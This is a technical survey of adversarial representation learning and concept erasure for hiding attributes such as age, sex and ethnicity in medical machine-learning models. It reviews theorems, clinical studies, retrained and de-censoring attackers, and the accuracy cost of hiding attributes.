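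To protect several attributes, the developer adds a discriminator for each. Rohanian and colleagues attached three to their COVID-19 network, for age, sex and ethnicity, and subtracted λ times the sum of the three losses. Hamm gives each attribute its own weight, so a hospital could put more effort into hiding ethnicity than age. Separate discriminators have a small weakness, because a representation can hide two attributes individually and still reveal something about their combination. For example, it could reveal that a patient is either a white woman or a non-white man without revealing which. An attacker who already knew the patient's sex could work out the ethnicity. A discriminator that predicts the combined group would fix this.

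After training, the developer discards the discriminators and keeps the encoder and the task head. Predictions therefore take no more computing than they would without the discriminators, and the hospital doesn't need to know a query patient's ethnicity to hide it. A discriminator's final accuracy is weak evidence of privacy, because the encoder was trained to defeat that particular network and an attacker can train a new one on the finished encoder's output.

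### Penalising mutual information

Some researchers have tried to avoid the contest between two networks by measuring directly how much the representation reveals. The usual measure is *mutual information*. If A is the attribute and Z the representation,

I(Z; A) = H(A) − H(A | Z),

where H(A) is the uncertainty about the attribute, in bits, before anyone sees the representation, and H(A | Z) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If half the patients are male, H(A) is 1 bit. The mutual information is then 1 if the representation gives sex away entirely and 0 if it reveals nothing.

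Penalizing mutual information is equivalent to training the encoder against an ideal discriminator. Zhao and colleagues prove that the lowest average loss any discriminator can reach is H(A | Z). Mutual information is H(A) − H(A | Z), and H(A) does not depend on the encoder, so raising the ideal discriminator's loss lowers the mutual information by the same amount. But a real discriminator's loss is at or above the ideal one, so estimating mutual information from it tends to make the representation look more private than it is.

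*Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training* (2018) derives an upper bound on the mutual information and trains the encoder to lower that bound, without using a discriminator. If the bound is small, the leak must be small too. The method still needs attribute labels during training, but not afterwards. The bound is difficult to calculate. Hamm points out that mutual information is hard to estimate for data with many continuous values unless one assumes that they follow a simple distribution, and gives this as a reason to prefer a classifier's loss.

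The two approaches can also work together. *Invariant Representations from Adversarially Censored Autoencoders* (2018) trains an encoder and a decoder that reconstructs the record. The decoder receives the attribute as a separate input, so the representation doesn't have to contain it, and a discriminator helps remove any information about the attribute that remains.

### Erasing an attribute with a formula

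Both approaches so far require training the encoder. Many hospitals use a ready-made encoder that they cannot easily retrain. *Concept erasure* may be more practical for them because it removes the attribute from representations that already exist.

The best-known version, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), comes from the 2023 paper *LEACE*. It protects against linear classifiers, which multiply each number in the representation by a weight and add up the results. For such a classifier, a group's average score equals the score of the group's average representation. If men and women have the same average representation, every set of weights therefore gives them the same average score. *LEACE* proves that no linear classifier can predict the attribute better than one that ignores the representation if, and only if, the groups have the same average representation. "Better" here means a lower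 expected loss under any convex loss function, including cross-entropy.

The method makes the averages equal in three steps:

1. Subtract the overall average from each representation, then rescale and rotate the result so that its numbers are uncorrelated and equally variable. This is called whitening.
2. Find the direction in which the groups' averages differ, and measure how far each patient lies along it.
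3. Convert that component back to the original scale and subtract it from the patient's representation.

In symbols, r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ), where x is the representation, μ is its overall average, W whitens, P keeps only the component along the direction found in step 2, and W⁺ undoes the whitening.

Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of men and women, with an average representation of (0.5, 1) for men and (−0.5, −1) for women. Suppose also that the two numbers are uncorrelated and equally variable, so whitening makes no difference. The averages differ along the direction (1, 2). A patient at (2, 1) has a component of (0.8, 1.6) along that direction, and subtracting it leaves (1.2, −0.6). The same operation moves both group averages to (0, 0). Of all the linear transformations that equalise the averages, this one has the smallest mean squared change to the representations. For an attribute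 with two values, the transformation removes one direction from a representation that may contain hundreds of numbers.

Other kinds of classifier can still recover the attribute when the averages are equal. If the second number were always 0 for women and either −2 or 2 for men, with equal frequency, both groups would average 0 and LEACE would leave the representation unchanged. An attacker could then identify everyone's sex by squaring the number.

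He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, measured this weakness on a large set of celebrity photographs labelled with features such as smiling. They applied LEACE to the output of four image encoders and tried to recover the erased feature. A linear classifier had an AUC of exactly 0.5 on the photographs used to fit the eraser, as the theory requires. On new photographs it scored 0.54 to 0.55, because the averages of a finite sample never quite match those of new data. A small neural network reached 0.86 to 0.90, and nonlinear attackers also recovered erased information when LEACE was applied to hospital chest X-rays.

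### What Theorem 3.1 guarantees

A guarantee against every attacker, linear or not, would be much more useful to a hospital. Theorem 3.1 of Zhao and colleagues comes closest. Let H* be the uncertainty, in bits, that remains about a two-valued attribute once the attacker has seen the representation produced by the best possible encoder for the objective. Then any attacker's probability of guessing wrong is at least

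H* / (2 log₂(6/H*)).

The proof uses the fact that anyone who knows the attacker's guess and whether it was wrong also knows the attribute. The uncertainty about the attribute that remains after the guess therefore can't exceed the uncertainty about whether the guess was wrong. Because the attacker worked out the guess from the representation, at least H* bits of uncertainty about the attribute must remain. If the attacker were almost never wrong, there would be almost no uncertainty about whether a guess was wrong, so a large H* means the attacker must often be wrong.

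The last step of the proof replaces an exact but awkward function with a simpler one, which weakens the result. The table gives both versions.

| Remaining uncertainty (bits) | Minimum error by the theorem's formula | Minimum error before the last step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 19% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 16% | 32% |
| 0.5 | 7% | 11% |
| 0.1 | 0.8% | 1.3% |

With 1 bit of uncertainty remaining, the representation reveals nothing about the attribute and every attacker is wrong half the time, but the error rate guaranteed by the formula is only 19%. The guarantee is even weaker for a rare attribute. If 5% of patients have it, the initial uncertainty is only 0.29 bits, so the guaranteed error rate can't exceed about 3%, however well the encoder hides the attribute.

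The theorem also assumes that the attacker has no other information related to the attribute. For example, an attacker who knows that a representation came from a maternity ward can infer the patient's sex without using the representation.

None of this guarantees that a particular trained network hides the attribute. Zhao and colleagues state the theorem for an encoder that solves the objective perfectly against discriminators of unlimited power, and training a real network may not find that encoder. The proof would work for any encoder, but it requires the true value of the remaining uncertainty, which is unknown for a real network. In their experiments, Zhao and colleagues substituted the loss of the best adversary they had found. Apart from sampling error, that loss can overstate the uncertainty but not understate it, because a better adversary might exist. If the best adversary found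 has a loss of 0.9 bits, the formula gives a minimum error of 16%. If a stronger one could reach 0.3 bits, the true guarantee would be at most 3.5%.

Zhao and colleagues report that the attackers they trained made at least as many errors as the formula predicted. This is a fair check of the algebra, but it doesn't show how well a stronger attacker would do.

### What the method needs and how training fails

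The discriminator needs the correct value of the attribute for its training records, so a hospital that wants to hide ethnicity must first collect it. Missing or wrong labels weaken the discriminator. Rohanian and colleagues also tried a technique that needs no such labels. At each step, it shifts the representation slightly in the direction that most increases the diagnostic loss and trains the network to predict correctly anyway. They expected this to make the representation less informative to an attacker, but the training objective does not refer to age, sex or ethnicity, so any protection is a side effect.

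The developer must also decide in advance what to hide. The objective doesn't protect an attribute that has no discriminator, even if the attribute is as sensitive as HIV status. Hamm warns that filtered data may become unsafe if people's views of what is sensitive change. If a hospital then retrains its encoder to hide more attributes, it still can't recall the representations it has already shared.

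Training can go wrong even with good labels. In some contests of this kind, the objective has a mathematical structure that lets simple iterative methods reliably approach a solution that neither the encoder nor the discriminator can improve on. Hamm shows that the privacy part of the objective lacks this structure even when both are linear. Edwards and Storkey describe their alternating updates as a heuristic with no guarantee of convergence.

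Edwards and Storkey identify balancing the encoder and discriminator as the main difficulty. In the worked example, the gradient that reaches the encoder from the discriminator is the discriminator's error multiplied by its weights. If the discriminator gives the correct sex a probability of 0.99, the error is only 0.01, so the encoder hardly changes even though the representation still reveals sex. If the discriminator has learned nothing, its weights don't give the gradient a useful direction. Edwards and Storkey tried pausing the discriminator's updates when its accuracy exceeded about 90%, and the encoder's updates when the discriminator's accuracy fell below about 60%. This sometimes improved results.

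A discriminator that is too weak is the more dangerous fault, because its failure to detect the attribute looks like successful hiding. *Adversarial Learned Fair Representations using Dampening and Stacking* (2022), which dampens the interaction between the two networks to stabilize training, warns that a strong adversary may still recover what a weak one missed. It suggests training against a series of increasingly strong adversaries. The discriminator should be at least as powerful as the task head, a condition that Ganin and colleagues' theory requires.

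A large λ can also make training unstable. The encoder is rewarded most when the discriminator is confidently wrong, so it can push men's representations past women's instead of just up to them. The discriminator then learns the reversed pattern, the encoder can reverse it again, and the cycle can continue indefinitely. A variant called maximum entropy training rewards the encoder for making the discriminator's predictions uncertain instead of wrong, but it was less stable than gradient reversal when Zhao and colleagues compared them on the census data. With λ at 5, the variant's accuracy at predicting income fell to 79%, compared with 84% for gradient reversal, and varied much more from run to run.

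The attacker's accuracy on gender in those runs averaged 57%, with a standard deviation of 17 points. That average is below the 67.5% that always naming the more common gender would achieve, but it may not be evidence of excellent privacy. The attacker would have had almost exactly the same figures if it had named the more common gender for everybody in seven of the ten runs and the less common one in the other three. If the attack network collapsed in this way, its accuracy doesn't show what a working one could recover.

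## Do hidden attributes stay hidden from an attacker who retrains?

In the main clinical study of adversarial representation learning as a privacy defence, Rohanian and colleagues used Oxford's hospital records to build a network that diagnoses COVID-19. The defence reduced their attackers' accuracy to roughly the level of guessing, and the network diagnosed almost as well as before. But those attackers had been trained on a different encoder from the one they were attacking. Attackers retrained on the defended encoder usually recover much of what it was meant to hide.

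### The Oxford COVID-19 study

The records came from emergency visits to Oxford's hospitals between November 2017 and March 2021. The team took all 3,081 with a positive PCR test and an equal number of the 112,121 negative ones, for a total of 6,162 visits. All the negatives date from before the pandemic. PCR tests miss about 30% of infections, so a negative result in 2020 was weak evidence that the patient didn't have the virus.

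Rohanian and colleagues compared three versions of the network: one with no defence, one with discriminators for age, sex and ethnicity, using gradient reversal with λ set to 2, and one with the label-free technique that perturbs the representation during training. For each attribute, they trained an attacker on the undefended encoder's output, then ran it without retraining on the output of each defended encoder.

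| | No defence | Gradient reversal | Perturbation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attack AUC, age | 0.813 | 0.574 | 0.472 |
| Attack AUC, sex | 0.693 | 0.457 | 0.519 |
| Attack AUC, ethnicity | 0.627 | 0.511 | 0.487 |
| Task AUC, Oxford | 0.862 | 0.855 | 0.857 |
| Task AUC, Birmingham (42,719 patients) | 0.864 | 0.859 | 0.853 |
| Task AUC, Bedfordshire (1,878 patients) | 0.861 | 0.851 | 0.812 |
| Task AUC, Portsmouth (38,581 patients) | 0.857 | 0.853 | 0.817 |

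The last three rows come from hospital groups that contributed nothing to training. Gradient reversal reduced performance by about 0.01 at most. Perturbation seemed to reduce performance slightly less than gradient reversal at Oxford, but it reduced it by 0.05 at Bedfordshire and 0.04 at Portsmouth, so a hospital that tested only on its own patients would have picked the wrong method. The attacks used only Oxford patients.

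AUC is the safest figure to use from these tests because some of the others are inconsistent. For the undefended network at Birmingham, the paper reports a precision (the share of positive predictions that are correct) of 73%, but the sensitivity and specificity in the same table give a precision of about 7%. Only 624 of the patients there had COVID-19, and at those rates the network would flag about 460 of them along with some 5,900 people who didn't have the virus. The Oxford results have a milder inconsistency, since the accuracy, sensitivity and specificity fit a test set in which a third of the patients had COVID-19, not half.

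Rohanian and colleagues also checked whether the discriminators made the network perform worse for particular groups. They trained it on one group, such as men, and tested it on the other, in both directions for sex, ethnicity and age. Gradient reversal changed the AUC by less than 0.002 in each of the six tests. This is a weak test of the defence, because a discriminator for sex has nothing to learn from a training set of only men.

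### How an attack can fail on an encoder that hides nothing

The numbers in a representation have no fixed order or meaning. Swapping two of them, along with the matching weights in the last layer, leaves the network's predictions unchanged. The network's random starting weights partly determine which number carries information about a patient's sex. An attacker who has learned to read sex from the tenth number will therefore do badly on a network that carries it in the fortieth.

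In the invented example below, each representation has two numbers. One of them, d, reflects the diagnosis, which is equally common in men and women. The attacker trained on encoder A and learned that a positive first number means a man.

| Encoder | Men | Women | AUC of the attacker from encoder A | AUC of a retrained attacker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, undefended | (1, d) | (−1, d) | 1 | 1 |
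| B, undefended, different starting weights | (d, 1) | (d, −1) | 0.5 | 1 |
| C, undefended, different starting weights | (−1, d) | (1, d) | 0 | 1 |
| D, defended successfully | (0, d) | (0, d) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The old attacker scores 0.5 on both encoder B, which fully reveals sex, and encoder D, which fully hides it. The two can be distinguished only by retraining the attacker. Real networks fall between these extremes, but the Oxford attack's result is ambiguous in the same way.

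Two controls would have resolved this. The first is to freeze the defended encoder, run labelled records through it, train a new attack network on the outputs, and score that network on patients it hasn't seen. The second is to train another undefended network from different starting weights and apply the old attackers to it. If the AUC for age also fell from 0.81 to about 0.57 on that network, the discriminators would account for little of the fall seen with the defended encoder.

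Rohanian and colleagues say they wanted to keep the attackers blind to the defended encoder's strategy. This doesn't match the scenario in their own paper, where the attacker can see the model and its parameters. It also falls short of their definition of privacy, which concerns an attacker trained on the encoder under attack. It would suit an outsider who had studied an old version of the network and couldn't run records through the new one.

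The perturbation results make a mismatch more plausible. For age and sex, the label-free network's attack AUCs are closer to 0.5 than those of the network trained specifically to hide these attributes. Perturbation may remove demographic information as a side effect, but the same pattern would appear if almost any change to training altered the representation enough to make an old attacker less accurate.

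The discriminators' low accuracy does not show that the attributes were hidden either. It fell below 50% during training and stayed there, although always guessing the larger group would have scored 53% for age, 54% for sex and 68% for ethnicity. The representation was misleading the discriminators, but another network might still be able to infer the attributes from it.

An attack that succeeds without retraining is stronger evidence than one that fails, because it shows that some information is still there. The 0.574 for age is therefore a minimum. So is the result for sex, since an attacker who reversed every answer would turn 0.457 into 0.543. With about 1,200 test patients, an attacker guessing at random would score that far from 0.5 only about one time in a hundred. The study doesn't show whether a retrained attacker would do no better than these figures or get close to the undefended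 ones.

The same gap appears elsewhere in medical imaging. *AI Alignment in Medical Imaging* (2025) trained a classifier that distinguished two racial groups in real images with an AUC above 0.96. It then used a generator to reduce the signs of race in the images and applied the classifier without retraining it, and the classifier's performance dropped sharply. A mismatch between the old classifier and the altered data is less of a worry here than with representations, because pixels stay in the same place from one image to the next. But a new classifier trained on the altered images might still find traces of race that the old one had not needed.

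### The discriminator's score against a fresh attacker's

Rohanian and colleagues took their formulation of gradient reversal from Elazar and Goldberg's *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (2018), whose main message is that the discriminator's score should not be trusted. Elazar and Goldberg trained a network to judge whether a tweet was positive or negative, and trained a discriminator to predict the writer's race. The race labels were estimated from the writer's location and dialect. Each race label applied to half the tweets, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

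In Elazar and Goldberg's experiments on tweets, an attacker could predict race from an undefended representation with 64.5% accuracy. Adversarial training reduced the discriminator's accuracy to 49.0%, which is close to chance. They then froze the encoder and trained a new attacker with the same architecture as the discriminator, on the same tweets. It reached 56.0% accuracy, and 59.7% on tweets that had played no part in the adversarial training.

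In three other tests, the network had to predict whether a tweet mentioned another user:

| Hidden attribute | Attacker, no defence | Retrained attacker, with defence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

In each case the discriminator was correct about 50% of the time. The defence removed some of the information about race but little about gender or age.

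A new attacker probably succeeds where the discriminator failed because it can train on a fixed encoder for as long as necessary. During adversarial training, each time the discriminator learns a useful pattern, the encoder changes that pattern and the discriminator has to learn a new one. Elazar and Goldberg ruled out overfitting, in which the encoder would have removed the attributes only from the tweets it was trained on, by showing that new attackers recovered the attributes from those tweets too.

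They also tried to strengthen the defence by making the discriminator up to 27 times as wide, raising λ as high as 5, and training against several discriminators at once. Using five discriminators lowered the retrained attacker's score on the first task from 56.0% to 54.8%, but with ten, the network couldn't learn the task at all. None of the settings stopped the leak, and none worked best in every case.

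The attacker did better when the researchers made race and sentiment correlated in the training data. It was right 73.5% of the time without a defence and 60.6% with the standard defence. Every wider discriminator they tried left more information exposed than the standard discriminator. Medical data will often resemble this case, because many diseases are more common in one sex or age group.

### Retrained attackers on health records

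Song and Shmatikov ran the test on their mortality-risk network, whose undefended representation had revealed patients' age ranges. They added a discriminator, gave the attacker the same architecture, and retrained it on the defended encoder's output. The table shows this experiment beside four of their non-medical ones. The last column is the share of the attacker's advantage over guessing that remained after the defence.

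| Data and task | Hidden attribute | Task accuracy, before and after | Attack accuracy, before and after | Guessing | Advantage that survived |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Health records, mortality risk | Age range | 84.3% → 80.2% | 32.5% → 32.0% | 16.0% | 97% |
| Face photographs, gender | Race | 90.4% → 90.2% | 62.2% → 53.3% | 42.5% | 55% |
| Celebrity photographs, gender | Identity | 98.8% → 97.9% | 33.7% → 30.2% | 1.4% | 89% |
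| Photographs of places, indoor or outdoor | Type of scene | 91.4% → 90.8% | 31.0% → 12.6% | 1.4% | 38% |
| Tweets, writer's age | Identity | 76.2% → 58.0% | 38.5% → 34.3% | 6.9% | 87% |

The health records gave the worst result for privacy. Always predicting the more common outcome would be right for 66.3% of patients. Measured from that baseline, the defence removed almost a quarter of what the network had learned about mortality risk, while the attacker lost 3% of what it had learned about age. Part of the difficulty may be that age strongly predicts mortality, so an encoder can't easily keep information about one and discard the other.

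Earlier work had reported better protection on the same kind of data. Song and Shmatikov attributed this to that work's weaker attacker, a logistic regression, which is less powerful than the discriminator the encoder had already learned to defeat.

Giving the discriminator more weight didn't solve the problem either. On the celebrity photographs and the tweets, it hurt task performance but reduced the attacker's success little or not at all. On the face photographs, the attacker did better. A penalty on mutual information, which uses no discriminator, worked better on the health records. Task accuracy was 82.6%, and attack accuracy was 26.6%, which is still well above guessing.

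Zheng and Li (2022), in *InfoCensor*, repeated the health-record test with their own code and got a similar result. They trained attackers under eight different settings and reported the most successful. The best attacker identified the age range for 30.0% of patients without a defence and 29.7% with adversarial training. For age, they set λ to only 0.1 because larger values hurt task performance. At that strength, the defence didn't reduce task accuracy, but it hid almost nothing. For gender, they set λ to 1, and the defence still didn't help. The attacker's accuracy was 59.7% without it and 60.0% with it.

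The paper's own method adds random noise to the representation during both training and use, and penalises an estimate of the mutual information. It cut the attacker's accuracy on age to 21.0%, while task accuracy fell from 83.1% to 82.0%. The attacker's accuracy on gender was 55.0% and varied by only a few hundredths of a percentage point across several variants of the method, as it would if the attacker guessed the more common gender for everyone.

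This is the best result on these records, though it comes from the method's inventors. It assumes that the attacker sees only one noisy representation per patient. If a hospital sent the same record through the encoder many times, an attacker could average the outputs and remove much of the noise.

### De-censoring

An attacker can do more than retrain. Song and Shmatikov developed a method that first converts the defended representation into one that is easier to read:

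1. The attacker trains a separate network to predict the sensitive attribute directly from labelled records. Nothing in this network hides the attribute.
2. The attacker runs each record through both this network and the hospital's encoder, which gives pairs of undefended and defended representations.
3. The attacker trains a small translator network T to turn the defended representation z into something close to the undefended one, z_aux, by minimising the squared distance ‖T(z) − z_aux‖².
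4. The attacker trains a classifier to predict the attribute from the translator's output.
5. When a query patient's representation arrives, the attacker translates it and runs the classifier.

The translator receives only the defended representation, so it can't add information about the query patient. Any improvement in the attacker's accuracy must come from information that was already there but that the ordinary attacker missed. De-censoring raised accuracy on race in the face photographs from 53.3% to 59.4%, most of the way back to the undefended 62.2%. Accuracy on scene type rose from 12.6% to 19.7%. On the health records, accuracy rose by only about half a percentage point, because the defence had hidden so little.

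De-censoring is therefore most useful for testing a defence that seems to work. If a retrained attacker had scored close to guessing on the Oxford encoder, it would still have been worth trying a translator before concluding that the encoder had removed information about age.

### Attributes missing from the training data

A discriminator needs examples of each value of the attribute. Song and Shmatikov tested what happens without them by training networks to recognise gender from faces of one race only. They then trained an attacker to identify race from the networks' representations of faces of four races. The attacker was right 61% to 62% of the time, whichever race the network had trained on, compared with 62.2% for a network trained on all the races.

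The networks had evidently learned general facial features that differ between races, and could learn them from faces of a single race. If clinical encoders behave the same way, a hospital whose patients are nearly all white couldn't train a useful discriminator for ethnicity, but its encoder could still reveal ethnicity when a hospital in a more diverse city used it. So far the evidence for this comes from photographs of faces, not medical records.

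The protection also depends on which layer of the network the discriminator is applied to. Song and Shmatikov found that hiding an attribute in the last layer of the encoder left it usable in earlier ones. Hiding it in the earliest layer, at full strength, could reduce accuracy at recognising gender by 45 percentage points. If an engineer later moved the split between hospital and server to an earlier layer, perhaps to save computing on the hospital's side, the hospital would send out a representation that no discriminator had protected.

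### Clinical tests since 2023

Few recent clinical studies retrain the attacker, and those that do are mostly about fairness. Fairness researchers ask whether a diagnostic model relies on race or sex. Privacy is a stricter goal, since a model can make a diagnosis without using an attribute and still encode it in its representation.

The largest such study is by Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. They trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston, a third of them with adversarial methods. To measure how much demographic information a model carried, they froze its encoder and trained a new logistic regression, a weak form of retrained attacker, to predict age, race or sex from the encoder's output.

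They used the scores mainly to choose models that would be fair at other hospitals. Models that revealed less about demographics tended to have smaller gaps between groups in how often they missed disease. When they compared training methods on X-rays from elsewhere, a form of adversarial training gave the smallest gaps on average. This suggests the discriminators changed something useful in the representation. However, the gap in missed diagnoses doesn't measure how often an attacker would correctly guess a patient's race.

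*Towards Fair Medical AI* (Zheng, Jacobs and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest clinical figures. The study used lung scans from a US cancer screening trial, with 10,299 patients for training and 2,199 for testing. A ready-made encoder from Google had turned each scan into 1,408 numbers. The researchers couldn't retrain that encoder, so they trained a smaller network to transform its output, using a discriminator for age and sex as the adversary. They then fitted new linear attackers to the transformed representations.

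| | Original representation | After adversarial training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attack AUC, sex | 0.999 | 0.669 |
| Average error in predicting age | 2.7 years | 4.2 years |
| Accuracy, lung cancer within one year | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| Accuracy, lung cancer within two years | 97.7% | 97.7% |

This is a real reduction that a mismatch between encoders can't explain. An attacker who had been able to identify almost every patient's sex was left with a fairly weak signal. The result for age may be stronger than it looks, because all the patients were between 55 and 74. If their ages were evenly spread, guessing the midpoint for everyone would give an average error of about five years.

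The cancer accuracy figures are less informative, because few people in a screening programme develop lung cancer within a year, and a model that never predicted cancer would also have very high accuracy. Zheng and colleagues report that the task AUC, a more informative measure, rose slightly.

But their attackers were all linear. When He and colleagues tested LEACE, a small neural network recovered most of what a linear attacker had missed. Unlike adversarial training, LEACE specifically targets linear attackers, so the gap between linear and nonlinear attackers may well be smaller for the lung scans. Still, the 0.669 for sex is a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve, and a nonlinear or de-censoring attack could score higher.

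## How much accuracy must be given up to hide an attribute?

Adversarial training hid much of the information about sex in the lung scans without making cancer harder to predict. On the health records, it lowered the mortality-risk network's accuracy by four percentage points and hid almost nothing about age. The loss of accuracy depends heavily on how closely the attribute is related to the disease, and in a simple case the smallest possible loss can be calculated from the disease rates alone.

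### A disease that is more common in older patients

Suppose that a disease affects 10% of a hospital's younger patients and 30% of its older ones, and that the hospital's encoder hides age completely. The representations of younger and older patients then have the same distribution. The last layer sees only the representation, so it flags the same share of patients as ill in both groups. Call that share p. In each group, the share flagged minus the share who are ill equals the false alarms minus the missed cases. This difference can't be larger than the two kinds of error added together, so:

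1. Error rate for younger patients ≥ |p − 0.10|
2. Error rate for older patients ≥ |0.30 − p|
3. Sum of the two error rates ≥ |p − 0.10| + |0.30 − p| ≥ 0.20

The hospital can't avoid errors, but it can choose which patients they affect. The table shows the best possible outcomes for 1,000 patients in each group.

| Patients flagged in each group | Younger patients (100 ill) | Older patients (300 ill) | Sum of error rates |
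| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | No errors | 200 missed cases | 0.20 |
| 200 | 100 false alarms | 100 missed cases | 0.20 |
| 300 | 200 false alarms | No errors | 0.20 |

A network that flagged nobody would have error rates of 10% and 30%, which add up to 0.40. If the hospital hides age completely, it can reduce that sum by at most half, however good its data and network are.

Zhao and Gordon (2019) proved in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* that, in general, when the attribute is perfectly hidden, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least the difference between the groups' disease rates. They also covered imperfect hiding. An attacker can always guess "older" when the network predicts disease, and the inference advantage of that guess is the difference between the groups' rates of positive predictions. If no attacker has an advantage above ADV, those rates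 can differ by at most ADV. When the disease rates differ by 0.20, the minimum sum of errors is then 0.20 − ADV, which falls to zero at an advantage of 0.20.

The result gives a minimum error, which a real network may already exceed without hiding anything. Zhao and Gordon trained networks to predict high income from US census data while hiding gender. In the data, 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women had high incomes, so hiding gender perfectly would require the error rates for men and women to add up to at least 0.197. The undefended network's error rates already added up to 0.275.

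| Weight on the discriminator (λ) | Overall error | Sum of error rates for men and women | Difference in positive predictions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No discriminator | 15.7% | 0.275 | 0.189 |
| 0.1 | 15.9% | 0.278 | 0.190 |
| 1 | 16.2% | 0.286 | 0.113 |
| 5 | 16.6% | 0.295 | 0.032 |
| 50 | 20.1% | 0.360 | 0.028 |

Increasing λ to 5 removed most of the difference in positive predictions and raised the overall error by less than one percentage point. Increasing it to 50 added another 3.5 points of error and hid gender hardly any better. The last column covers only an attacker who guesses gender from the income prediction, so an attacker retrained on the whole representation might have done much better.

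### A valid but loose theorem

Zhao and colleagues proved two limits of the same kind specifically for attribute inference. Both measure the difference between the groups' disease rates by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, D, which runs from 0 bits for identical distributions to 1 bit for distributions that never overlap. According to Theorem 3.3, if ADV is no larger than D, then

sum of the two error rates ≥ ½(√D − √ADV)².

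For disease rates of 10% and 30%, D is the uncertainty at the average rate of 20% minus the average of the uncertainties at 10% and 30%:

D = 0.7219 − ½(0.4690 + 0.8813) = 0.0468 bits.

When the attacker has no advantage, the theorem gives a minimum of 0.0468/2, or about 0.023. This minimum is correct, since any sum above 0.20 is also above 0.023, but a hospital that relied on it would greatly underestimate how much accuracy it must give up to hide age.

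Most of the gap comes from one step in the proof. If 30% of older patients are ill and the network flags only 10%, the error rate in that group is at least 0.20. The proof replaces this 0.20 with the divergence between 30% and 10%, which is only 0.047. A later inequality involving square roots halves the result.

Theorem 3.2 takes a different form, in which the two groups' accuracies add up to at most 2 − D/3 + ADV, so their errors add up to at least D/3 − ADV.

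| Strongest attacker's advantage | Minimum from Zhao and Gordon | Minimum from Theorem 3.3 | Minimum from Theorem 3.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.023 | 0.016 |
| 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.007 | 0.006 |
| 0.05 | 0.15 | Does not apply | 0 |

Zhao and Gordon's limit is stronger for any pair of disease rates, because D is never larger than the difference between the two rates.

### When hiding is cheap and when it is costly

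If a disease is equally common in the two groups that the attribute distinguishes, the minimum loss of accuracy is zero. Hiding the attribute may then reduce accuracy only slightly, provided that doctors would read the same measurements in the same way for both groups.

Hiding an attribute can reduce accuracy substantially when the attribute is a real risk factor. Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues (2023), in *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?*, give the example of breast cancer, which is far more common in women than in men. A classifier that flagged equal shares of both would make no clinical sense. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, cite melanoma, which is more common in people with lighter skin, and keloid scarring, which is more common in people with darker skin.

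Reference ranges cause a problem that disease rates don't capture. Doctors usually diagnose anaemia when haemoglobin is below 130 grams per litre in men and below 120 in women, so a reading of 125 means anaemia in a man but not in a woman. If an encoder passes on the raw reading, it reveals something about the patient's sex, but blurring the reading makes anaemia harder to detect. The encoder could instead pass on how far the reading is above or below the patient's threshold, which preserves the diagnosis and reveals much less about sex. It would then need to be given the patient's sex or infer it from the other measurements.

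Hiding an attribute can also blur differences in severity. Petersen and colleagues point out that if older patients with a disease tend to be sicker than younger ones, an encoder that makes the two groups look alike has to give some severely ill older patients the same representation as moderately ill younger ones. The task AUC for detecting the disease might not change, but the representation would mislead a doctor who used it to decide whom to treat first.

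One way a hospital can give up less accuracy is to hide age only among patients with the same diagnosis. The representation may then reveal that a patient is ill, and therefore somewhat more likely to be older, but nothing else about age. In the example above, no attacker's advantage could exceed 0.20, and the minimum error would be zero.

The other is to add age back after the encoder has hidden it. Zhao and Gordon's result assumes that the final decision depends only on the representation. Suppose the encoder outputs each patient's risk rank within their age group. The ranks have the same distribution in both groups, so they don't reveal age. An outside server could process them and return a score. The hospital could then flag the top 10% of younger patients and the top 30% of older ones on its own machines. If the ranking were perfect, there would be no errors. This works only if the hospital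 knows the patient's age and makes the final decision itself.

### Some attribute always leaks

A more ambitious goal is a representation that reveals the diagnosis and nothing else. Researchers had proposed this goal informally, borrowing the least-privilege principle from computer security that a program should have only the access it needs. Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues (2024) first formally defined the goal in *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning* and proved that a useful representation can't achieve it if the diagnosis is always at least slightly uncertain.

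Let Y be the true diagnosis, Z the representation and S any other attribute of the patient's record. Stadler and colleagues measure usefulness and leakage as improvements in guessing:

- Usefulness = log₂ [ Pr(Y guessed correctly from Z) / Pr(Y guessed correctly without Z) ]
- Leakage of S = log₂ [ Pr(S guessed correctly from Z and Y) / Pr(S guessed correctly from Y alone) ]

Their Theorem 2 then implies that

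largest leakage of any S ≥ usefulness.

Suppose the hospital in the earlier example has equal numbers of younger and older patients, so 20% are ill overall. Always answering "healthy" is right 80% of the time. If the network is right 90% of the time, the most it could achieve with age completely hidden, it is right 1.125 times as often. An attacker who knows the diagnosis must then be able to guess some attribute correctly at least 1.125 times as often with the representation as without it. For example, the attacker's accuracy might rise from 50% to 56%.

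Leakage measures only what the representation reveals about an attribute beyond what the diagnosis reveals. A diagnosis correlated with the attribute already gives some of it away, which Stadler and colleagues call *fundamental leakage*. Here, an attacker who guesses "older" for every ill patient and "younger" for every healthy one is right 60% of the time without seeing any representation. Petersen and colleagues simulated two groups with randomly chosen rates of several diseases, and found that the diagnoses alone identified a person's group more accurately as the number of diseases increased. This matters for chest X-ray networks, many of which predict fourteen conditions at once.

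The theorem assumes that every diagnosis has a probability above zero for every possible record, so no record settles the diagnosis. If the record did settle it, the encoder could pass on only the diagnosis, which would leak nothing beyond the diagnosis itself. When the diagnosis is uncertain, the encoder can pass on only a guess, and the guess carries information about the record. For example, if the network predicts "no pneumonia" for a patient who turns out to have it, anyone who knows both facts learns that the X-ray probably looked clear. The assumption is realistic in medicine, where tests miss infections and radiologists disagree, but it also means that a hospital would break the rule even if it released only its network's prediction.

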